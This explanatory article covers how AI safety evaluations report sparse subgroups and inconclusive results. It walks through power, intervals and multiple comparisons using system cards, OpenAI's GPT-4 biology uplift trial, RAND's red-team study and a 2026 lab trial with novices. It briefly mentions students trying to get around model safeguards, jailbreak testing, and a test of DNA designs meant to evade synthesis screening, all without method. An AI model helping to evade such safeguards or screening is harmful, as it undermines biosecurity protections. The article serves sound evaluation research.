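# How Safety Evaluations Report Subgroups and Threat Categories with Too Little Data to Conclude

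## What an inconclusive result is and how reports present it

A safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI model could do, or how often it does harm. Testers may send the model thousands of dangerous requests and count the answers that help. They may also ask experts to plan an attack with it, or run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Developers publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

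Developers split the results of most large evaluations by threat category, a kind of harm tested separately, such as biological misuse or manipulation, and by subgroup, a part of the people or cases in the test, such as an age group, language or skill level. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, which makes 112 cells if every area appears in every language. Even a big test can leave very little data in each cell. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which hold fewer than three problems.

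A cell like that often yields an inconclusive result, meaning one compatible with both an acceptable level of harm and an unacceptable one. The line between the two is the decision threshold, a harm rate or capability level, fixed in advance, above which a developer or regulator would act. A small test can still be conclusive. If a model fails on 30 of 50 prompts and the threshold is 5%, the failure rate is clearly above the threshold without further testing.

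### One test, split

Suppose a developer has promised to delay a chatbot's release if it gives dangerous help in response to more than 5% of harmful prompts. A tester sends 1,000 such prompts, and the chatbot gives dangerous help 20 times, a failure rate of 2%. Another 1,000 prompts would have given a somewhat different rate, because each set is only a sample of what users might send. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. Here the interval is about 1.2% to 3.1%. Its upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at that confidence level, is below 5%, so the developer can go ahead.

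Now suppose that 50 of the prompts concerned manipulation and that the chatbot failed on one of them. The observed rate is again 2%, but the interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.65%. The result is inconclusive because the 5% threshold falls well inside that range. The low overall rate does not settle whether the manipulation rate is below 5%, since the other 950 prompts were about other things. Bowyer and colleagues note that in AI tests generally, prompts from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution, so testers cannot rely on the size of the whole dataset and have to calculate an interval for each sub-task.

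Both intervals above come from an exact method called Clopper–Pearson. A more common formula, which does worse on small cells, takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p and n prompts. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends this approach, with tests of hundreds or thousands of questions in mind. For the full 1,000 prompts, the formula gives 1.1% to 2.9%, close to the exact interval. For one failure in 50, it gives −1.9% to 5.9%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper bound is little more than half the exact one. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer and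 colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead, and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals somewhat too wide. For one failure in 50, Wilson's method gives 0.4% to 10.5%, so the conclusion about manipulation stays the same.

In its published tables, Anthropic prints a margin of error beside most rates but not beside perfect scores. In long conversations about child safety on the company's consumer product, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 100% of the time, and an earlier model, Opus 5, did so 99% (± 2%) of the time. The 100% is also an estimate from a sample, but without a margin it looks more certain than the 99%.

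All these intervals assume that the prompts are independent, but often they are not. Anthropic found that when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones. The company's 2026 system card includes a test of influence operations with 16 scenarios and 10 conversations for each. Those 160 conversations probably provide less information than 160 unrelated ones.

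### What a test could have found

Suppose the invented test also includes 40 prompts in Swahili, a language in which the chatbot's true failure rate is 2%. Each prompt then has a 98% chance of passing, so the chance that all 40 pass is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The tester would therefore see no failures in Swahili nearly half the time, even though the chatbot does fail in that language.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. If "detects" means "sees at least one failure", a test of 40 prompts has 55% power when the true failure rate is 2%, over 98% when it is 10%, and about 4% when it is 0.1%. A power figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the effect size it assumes. The same calculation can be reversed to find the smallest detectable effect, which is the smallest harm rate or difference that a test of a given size would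 probably reveal. With 40 prompts, the smallest detectable failure rate is 3.9% if "probably" means an 80% chance and 7.2% if it means 95%. The tester would need 149 Swahili prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a 2% failure rate.

Comparisons between groups require far more prompts. A tester needs roughly 1,140 prompts in each language to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between failure rates of 2% and 4%. Few evaluations have that many in any one language, so a developer who writes that the model behaves equally well in all of them has usually run a test that could reliably detect only large gaps.

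How much statistical power a study needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. Many researchers plan for 80%, which accepts a one-in-five chance of missing the effect they are looking for. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of dangerous capabilities should reverse the usual priorities and worry more about misses than false alarms, because overlooking a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They want such studies to start from the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement in people's performance, and to have at least 95% power to detect it. They say underpowered designs now dominate the literature.

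Power is of limited use for interpreting results because it describes a test before anyone runs it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against concluding that a test with 90% power that finds nothing has a 10% chance of having missed something. The 10% is how often such tests would miss an effect of the stated size if the effect were there and the test were repeated many times. Once the data are in, the confidence interval shows which rates remain compatible with them. A careful report can include both the power, to show what size of effect the test was designed to detect, and the interval, to show which rates are still plausible given the results.

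### The absence-of-evidence fallacy

Medical researchers used to call a trial "negative" when it showed no significant difference between two treatments, and many still do. By convention, a difference is not significant if its P value exceeds 5%. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the word "negative" because people take it to mean that the trial showed there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show one. That inference is the absence-of-evidence fallacy. It fails because, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, conventional P-value analysis can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour.

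Altman and Bland illustrated the fallacy with a trial that compared octreotide, a drug, with sclerotherapy, an older procedure, in patients with bleeding varices. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference they cared about was real. A test at the 5% level has about the same chance of a significant result when there is no difference, so the result could barely help distinguish the two cases. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

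This was not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials without significant results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1978 and 1979. Only 30% of them were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

When subgroups are compared, this mistake can make matching results look different. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both observe a difference of 3 units. One has a standard error of 2 and a P value of 0.13, and the other has a standard error of 1 and a P value of 0.003. Someone who sorts results into "significant" and "not significant" will report an effect in one population and none in the other, even though the two estimates are identical. In a safety evaluation, the noisier trial corresponds to the language or age group with few prompts, and sorting results this way makes the least-tested group look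 like the safest.

The slogan in Altman and Bland's title goes a little too far if one takes it literally, because finding nothing can be evidence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows when. If a search would be more likely to turn something up in a world where the danger exists than in one where it does not, then an empty-handed search must lower the probability of danger, at least slightly. How much it lowers it depends on a likelihood ratio:

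likelihood ratio = (chance of a clean result if the model is safe) ÷ (chance of a clean result if the model is dangerous)

A ratio of 1 means the clean result provides no evidence, and ratios further above 1 mean stronger evidence of safety.

If the harm tested by the 40 Swahili prompts is grave enough that a 2% failure rate is dangerous, while 0.1% is tolerable, a model at 0.1% will pass all 40 prompts 96% of the time, and a model at 2% will do so 45% of the time. A clean result is therefore about 2.2 times as likely from the tolerable model as from the dangerous one. A reader who began at even odds between the two should still put the chance of the dangerous one at 32% after seeing that result. With 200 clean prompts the ratio rises to about 47, and the same reader should lower that chance to about 2%. Forty clean prompts are stronger evidence against a 10% failure rate, with a ratio of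 65. If the tester never ran any Swahili prompts, a record without Swahili failures was certain either way, and the ratio is exactly 1. Stephens gives a medical example of this last case, in which someone who never looked for a drug's harmful side effects has not even slight evidence that it has none.

So finding no sign of a harm is good evidence that it is absent when the testers looked for it, their test had high power against the smallest harm that matters, and nothing hid the signs. In Stephens's example of hidden signs, clean snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend who likes to cover up tracks is staying there. Ordinary refusals can also hide what an AI model can do. Anthropic found that several of its biology tests were prone to understate the model's abilities because it declined the tasks, so the company took several of the scores from an earlier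 version without the usual safeguards. A low score from a model that refused half the questions would have been weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

### Four ways to present the same cell

An evaluator has four broad options for reporting the manipulation category, which had one failure in 50 prompts. They can leave it out, pool it (merge its data with other categories' data into one figure), print the result with an explicit label, or word it as a reassuring negative. The invented sentences below are all true of the same test, which had ten categories, 1,000 prompts and 20 failures.

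| Presentation | Invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Omission | "The table gives failure rates for our nine largest categories." |
| Pooling | "Across ten categories, the model failed on 2.0% of 1,000 prompts." |
| Explicit label | "Manipulation: 1 failure in 50 prompts (95% interval 0.05% to 10.65%); inconclusive against our 5% threshold." |
| Negative wording | "We found no evidence of elevated manipulation risk and no significant difference from other categories." |

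Developers have a good reason to omit results from small samples: the rates vary widely by chance, and readers may read meaning into the variation. If the true rate is 2%, about a third of repeated 50-prompt tests would show 0% and about a fifth would show 4%. But if a table has nine rows and the report doesn't mention a tenth for manipulation, readers cannot tell whether the developer tested manipulation and learned little or never tested it.

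Pooling is appropriate when the pooled parts address the same question. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which had found a significant effect. Together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors had been slow to appreciate the treatment because they had judged each trial separately. Pooling threat categories can hide a problem, because a model can be safe in one and dangerous in another. If the chatbot's true failure rate on manipulation had been 10%, the 50 prompts would have produced about five failures instead of one, but the pooled rate would have risen only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Anthropic pools its 16 policy areas and seven languages into a single rate, 94.67% harmless responses (± 0.73%) for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. According to the text beside the table, most of the gap between this model and Opus 5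 came from requests about illegal substances. The ± 0.73% margin applies only to the overall average, not to individual policy areas or languages such as illegal substances or Hindi.

Negative wording is the hardest to judge because the same words can follow a thorough search or almost none. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being a way around a model's safeguards. The card also describes how outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards, one of them with over 6,700 prompts, which helps readers judge how thorough the search was. "Comparable" is a weaker negative claim. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 60% (± 14%) of the time without a system prompt and its predecessor 54% (± 14%), and the card calls performance in this area comparable overall. If the two figures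 are independent, the margin on the difference is about 20 points, so the data are consistent with either a large improvement or a substantial decline. Anthropic prints the margins, so readers can calculate this themselves. To support a claim of "no important difference", the company would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within limits set beforehand.

Explicitly labeling a result as inconclusive takes more room and reads less well than the other three methods, and it puts an awkward sentence in the developer's public document. But it is the only one of the four that gives the reader the count, the range and the fact that the question is still open.

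### When more data would not help

A result can be inconclusive because there are too few observations, which is the simplest cause to fix, at least in principle. Two other causes can look the same in a report. The test may measure the wrong thing, or it may be saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

Researchers cannot ethically let volunteers build a real weapon, so they test dangerous abilities with harmless proxy tasks, which always risk measuring the wrong thing. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on such tasks does not always predict what people can do in real situations. They propose that researchers show that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before using it to assess the dangerous one. Anthropic has run into this problem with a test in which the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past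 the screening of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic's concern is not the small number of pathogens but that the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Testing more pathogens with the same grader would make the score more precise, but its meaning would still be uncertain. Anthropic intends to retire the test.

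A test can also be inconclusive because it is too easy, a problem called saturation. If a moderately capable model and a highly capable one both get nearly everything right, a top score is about equally likely from either. Adding similar questions keeps the likelihood ratio between them near 1, so the tester needs harder ones. In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. More runs against the same simulated people would narrow the interval around the score but would not address either problem.

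## OpenAI's GPT-4 biology trial: small groups and many comparisons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift trial that tested whether GPT-4, then the company's flagship model, helps people find dangerous biological information more easily than they could with the internet alone. With 100 participants, it was the largest trial of its kind at the time, but still too small to answer the question. OpenAI acknowledged this, but many people who wrote about the trial treated it as good news.

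Half of the participants were experts with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned half the people to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Everyone worked on the same five research tasks. Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult it was, for a total of five metrics.

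On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI saw no clear effect on the other three metrics and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, and OpenAI noticed students spending time trying to get around the safeguards. The students' smaller gain is therefore weak evidence about how much an unrestricted GPT-4 would help a novice.

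### How the correction works

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. If researchers run 50 such tests and none of the effects is real, they should expect two or three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a false alarm across many tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests, which is now 50 × 0.001, or 5%. This holds even if the tests are related, though the correction is then stricter than necessary.

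OpenAI compared the groups on all five metrics for each of five tasks and two cohorts, making 50 comparisons. In its appendix, OpenAI mentions a Bonferroni-corrected threshold but does not state in the text its value or how many comparisons went into it. The threshold would be 0.001 if OpenAI corrected for all 50 comparisons, or 0.005 if it corrected only for the ten accuracy comparisons.

The correction makes the test miss more real effects. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised experts' scores on one task by 0.7 standard deviations, so that the average expert with the model did better than about three-quarters of those without it. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level, the kind OpenAI used, would detect this about 79% of the time. At a threshold of 0.001, it would detect it only about 23% of the time. OpenAI would have needed about 65 people in each group to detect it roughly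 80% of the time at that threshold.

Accepting more misses makes sense when a false alarm is the worse mistake, as when a scientist searches hundreds of genes for a link to a disease. Misses matter more in studies of dangerous capabilities, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers in this area use lenient corrections and publish both corrected and uncorrected P values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals.

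### Footnote C

OpenAI stated that the accuracy gains were not significant, but added in a footnote that the difference would be statistically significant "if we only assessed total accuracy, and therefore did not adjust for multiple comparisons".

The main text and the footnote are consistent because they answer different questions. Checking which of 50 combinations of metric, task and cohort show a gain means running 50 tests, so the analysis should guard against false alarms. Checking whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate overall takes only one test, on the sum of each person's five accuracy scores. Although OpenAI put the overall result in a footnote, it is closer to what a developer needs to know before a release.

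There are reasons to be cautious about that answer, however. A single uncorrected test is fair only if the researchers chose it before they saw the data, and OpenAI listed five metrics without naming a primary one. The company also used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and reach significance more easily than two-sided ones. It is unclear whether "this difference" in the footnote refers to the experts, the students or both, and the text gives no P value for it.

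The footnote allows a rough check on OpenAI's headline finding that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". "At most" implies an upper bound, but the text gives no confidence interval. If the footnote refers to the experts and uses the same one-sided test, the standard error of their 0.88-point gain was no more than about 0.52. The upper end of the 95% interval could then be as high as 1.9 points, more than twice the average gain. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how large an increase would be dangerous, so it is unclear whether 1.9 points would still be mild, and even a precise estimate would have been hard to interpret.

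### One cell: 1 of 25 against 4 of 25

A few people can do very well without changing the average much, and they may matter most. OpenAI therefore also counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, which it chose as the threshold for increased concern. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +31 points, calculated by combining the two groups' Wilson intervals. Experts with the model were four times as likely to reach the level, with an interval from about 0.5 to 33. The data are compatible with GPT-4 halving the number of high scorers or increasing it well beyond the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as a safety concern.

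A real fourfold increase in the share of people who reach a worrying score could easily come out as "not significant" in a trial this small. If the true rates were 4% and 16%, a standard two-sided test would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference at the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small counts, would have about an 11% chance. At a threshold of 0.001, the standard test would almost never detect the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it, OpenAI would have needed about 97 experts in each group at the 0.05 threshold and about 212 at 0.001.

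### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had underreported the risk. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for cases where a researcher runs many tests with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one comes out significant. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to the model makes people more accurate. Marcus called the correction needless and, based on footnote C, concluded that OpenAI should have treated the result as significant.

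Marcus is right about the overall question. But OpenAI reported results for many separate tasks and metrics, so a reader who picks out the most striking one needs to account for chance. Marcus himself picks out such a result, the cell above, when he describes experts as four times more likely to succeed with the model. It is one of ten such comparisons, five for experts and five for students. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, which he also calls for, but poor evidence that the effect is real.

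Marcus's coin-flip argument is weaker because it treats the five tasks as independent. On all five, more experts reached the score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compares this to five coins all landing on a side named in advance, which has a 1 in 32 chance, and concludes that "even by that crude measure, the result is significant." But the same 50 experts did every task. If random assignment happened to put a few better researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task, even if GPT-4 didn't help.

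The chance that one group leads on every task depends on how closely people's scores on different tasks are related. If the correlation between any two tasks is 0.5, scores roughly follow a bell curve, and GPT-4 has no effect, the GPT-4 group has a 1 in 6 chance of the higher average on all five tasks, compared with 1 in 32 if the tasks were independent. Marcus also quotes a colleague who was impressed that nine of the ten accuracy comparisons across both cohorts pointed the same way. Ten fair coins would give at least nine heads about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in each cohort, the chance of at least nine comparisons favoring GPT-4 would be about 8%, even if it had no effect.

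The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones collected. Under the same assumption, the 125 answers from a group of 25 people provide about as much information about the group's average as 42 independent answers would. Adding up each person's scores before comparing the groups solves this problem because each person then counts once. The total-accuracy test in footnote C does this, and Marcus's case would be stronger if it relied on that test alone.

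Marcus also points out that a test like OpenAI's cannot prove that a model has no effect. An equivalence test, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for non-significant results, would not have supported the reassuring interpretation either. With an average gain of 0.88 points among 50 experts, OpenAI would have been unlikely to show that the true gain was below one point.

### OpenAI's own warnings

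OpenAI made several of these points itself. It listed statistical power among the trial's limitations and wrote that 100 participants allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes". The company deliberately kept the number of participants low, partly because of money and time and partly for safety. Every participant learns something about biological threats, and each repetition of the trial exposes a new group of people to that information.

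It also warned that common statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, while in tests of dangerous models false negatives may do far more harm. OpenAI intended the trial as a "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing, but it applied the correction in its main analysis, which made the tripwire less sensitive.

In its discussion section, OpenAI looked beyond statistical significance and concluded that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". This seems the best reading of the data, because the estimated gains for experts in accuracy and completeness were not trivial, and OpenAI described the effect sizes in its count of high scores as moderately large. It also noted that the true effect could be larger, because GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools and some participants with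 access chose not to use it. The effect could also be smaller, because models tend to write long answers, which may have raised the completeness scores of people who copied from them.

### Four versions of one result

Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* quoted OpenAI's caveat that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive, but did not mention footnote C or the trial's low statistical power.

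| Where | How the result appears |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's opening summary | "At most a mild uplift", not large enough to be conclusive |
| OpenAI's results section | Accuracy gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points, not statistically significant |
| OpenAI's footnote C | Statistically significant if total accuracy is the only test |
| Bloomberg's headline | GPT-4 "poses little risk" |

Other outlets went further. Quartz opened by saying that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats, though it later quoted OpenAI's more cautious interpretation. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* that the experts' 0.88-point gain was not significant. It then treated the trial as evidence that GPT-4 is no more likely than web search to help someone build a bioweapon, and welcomed this as an antidote to unfounded fears. This is the absence-of-evidence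 fallacy, and the article had just reported an estimate to the contrary.

Some journalists misreported the results. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4 made no significant difference except for a slight increase in the students' accuracy, although the experts' gain was larger and OpenAI called neither significant. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* reported the experts' 0.88-point gain as an "8.8% increase", which would be correct only if experts without the model had averaged 10 out of 10. The Verge, in *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, quoted footnote C and rightly suspected that the summary understated the advantage. But in its headline it confused a small improvement with a small probability, and it also said that all participants had gained a significant advantage, which is more than OpenAI wrote.

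Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) makes the opposite mistake to Quartz. Its headline presents a slight effect as established, but the trial could not rule out either no effect or a considerably larger one.

### RAND's red-team study

A week before OpenAI's publication, the research organisation RAND released a study of the same general question, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of three researchers played malicious groups and wrote attack plans over seven weeks. The main analysis compared 12 teams, four with internet access alone and eight that also had one of two unnamed language models. Experts rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

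Plans from teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans from teams without one (P = 0.64). The 12 published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but that is roughly the observed difference needed for statistical significance. If the true difference were 1.0 point, the result would fail to reach significance about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

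The study is still informative about average plans. The teams with a model averaged 3.30, and no plan reached 7, the lowest score that counts as satisfactory. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have left the typical plan unworkable. But one good plan is enough for an attack, and 12 teams are too few to show much about how often a model might help produce one. Scores also varied widely between teams. One extra team, experienced with language models, had the highest score, 5.24, though the researchers attributed this mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models had the lowest and third-lowest scores of the 15. One of the models also refused often, so the study is a poor guide to what that model could do without safeguards.

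Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but also that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models available in summer 2023. RAND's own newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), included only the stronger conclusion, stating that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" and suggesting that they do not increase the operational risk. The confidence interval includes an improvement of 0.8 points, so it cannot support such a definite statement.

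Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that RAND and OpenAI may both have overstated their conclusions and noted that the same score differences could have been significant with more participants. VentureBeat described the two studies as consistent because neither had found a significant difference, but their estimates pointed in opposite directions, with a gain for OpenAI's experts and a slight loss for RAND's teams. The estimates could both be right, because the studies used different models, tasks and scoring scales.

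Later summaries mostly reported only that the results were not statistically significant. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, lists the OpenAI and RAND studies in a table as having found "no statistically significant uplift". The table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) has "at most mild uplift; not sig." for OpenAI and "no significant uplift" for RAND. The entries in both tables omit OpenAI's footnote and the size of the effect each study could have detected.

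By June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. These judgments show that a reassuring result can quickly become outdated, even when it is sound. Because they concern stronger systems, they do not show that GPT-4 provided a real uplift in 2024.

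Researchers have since become more open about statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states plainly in its summary that the pilot was too small for significant results, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) estimates its power from the success rates observed in the trial. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still infers a lack of material uplift from too little data. Its trial compared two models with ten novices each, and 17 of the 20 novices scored zero. The report cites the small sample and an outlier, then says it "can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift".

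## The 2026 laboratory trial of novices: pooling when few succeed

OpenAI and RAND asked people for written answers and plans, but making a biological agent also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at the research nonprofit Active Site, reports a trial in the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI models help novices with that part. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, without a protocol or a teacher. Three of the tasks, called the core tasks, represent the main steps of building a virus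 from its genetic sequence.

Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, publicly recording their plans before participants started. Unlike OpenAI in its GPT-4 biology trial, they named a single main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

### Nine successes among 153 people

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

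The interval is this wide because a ratio of two rates depends on the number of successes much more than on the number of participants. A standard approximation shows this:

standard error of the logarithm of the ratio = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

The terms 1/4 and 1/5, from the nine people who succeeded, account for nearly all of the variance. The formula gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.83, close to the one Hong and colleagues calculated with a better method. Two more successes in the AI group would have turned an estimated 21% reduction in the success rate into an 18% increase. In its public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site acknowledged that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

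If AI access had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers' one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level would have detected the doubling only about 29% of the time. The researchers calculated a similar figure, 36%, for a doubling of the odds. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required about 280 people in each group. The result is some evidence against a doubling, but not strong evidence, because even if AI had doubled the rate, the AI group would have had no more successes than the internet group about one time in ten.

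Before the trial, the team expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect a gap that large. The tasks turned out to be much harder than pilot work and expert advice had suggested, so the test was weaker than planned.

The trial did rule out a large benefit from AI. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 higher. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it, and that 15-point gap is well outside the interval. When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30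 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems right, since they had expected a large benefit and the trial left a moderate one possible.

Whether a moderate effect would matter depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. A rise from 6.6% to 13.2% is less than seven points, but it would double the number of novices who succeed. Hong and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift, so they had no accepted threshold to compare the interval with. They conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That conclusion is fair if "substantially" means by 15 points, but not if it means a doubling.

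### Cell culture and the choice of analysis set

The results for the separate tasks were less sparse.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
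| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to significance, at 68.8% against 55.3% (P = 0.059).

That figure comes from the full analysis set, which includes everyone the researchers randomly assigned. They also analyzed a per-protocol set of 128 people, 64 in each group, nearly all of whom had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this set, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

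The AI group had 11 more successes than the internet group in both sets, 53 against 42 in the first and 51 against 40 in the second, the per-protocol set. Only four of the 25 people left out of the per-protocol set had succeeded at cell culture, so removing them raised both groups' success rates and widened the gap from 13.6 to 17.2 points. The interval for the gap was −1.8 to 28.1 points in the first set and 1.5 to 31.8 in the second. The two intervals support almost the same conclusion about the effect, even though only the second result is "significant".

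Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, and analyzing the full set of participants preserves that. Analyzing only those who kept attending may not, because people decide whether to continue after they know which tools they have. If AI access had kept discouraged people coming, or had led confident ones to leave early, the remaining participants in the two groups would no longer be comparable. Dropout was almost equal, 13 people against 12, so any distortion is probably small, though different kinds of people may have left each group. For some threats, the people who kept attending are still the more relevant group, because a determined attacker would not quit after three weeks.

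Hong and colleagues dealt with this properly by choosing the full set for the main analysis in advance and reporting both. Their wording is less consistent, because they report no significant difference in the success rate of any task in the abstract but write in the discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". The per-protocol result gives that claim some support, and so does the full set, where people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (P = 0.02). But the success-rate tests were one-sided, and the team did not correct for testing four individual tasks. AI probably does help with cell culture, though the trial has not established it.

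### How partial pooling works

With so few successes on the harder tasks, the team tried to learn more by combining all five. Simply adding up the successes would have let the easy tasks swamp the hard ones. They used partial pooling instead, which keeps a separate estimate for each task but pulls it toward the average. In its simplest form, the calculation for a harm rate is:

partially pooled rate = w × (the category's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the average rate)

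w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

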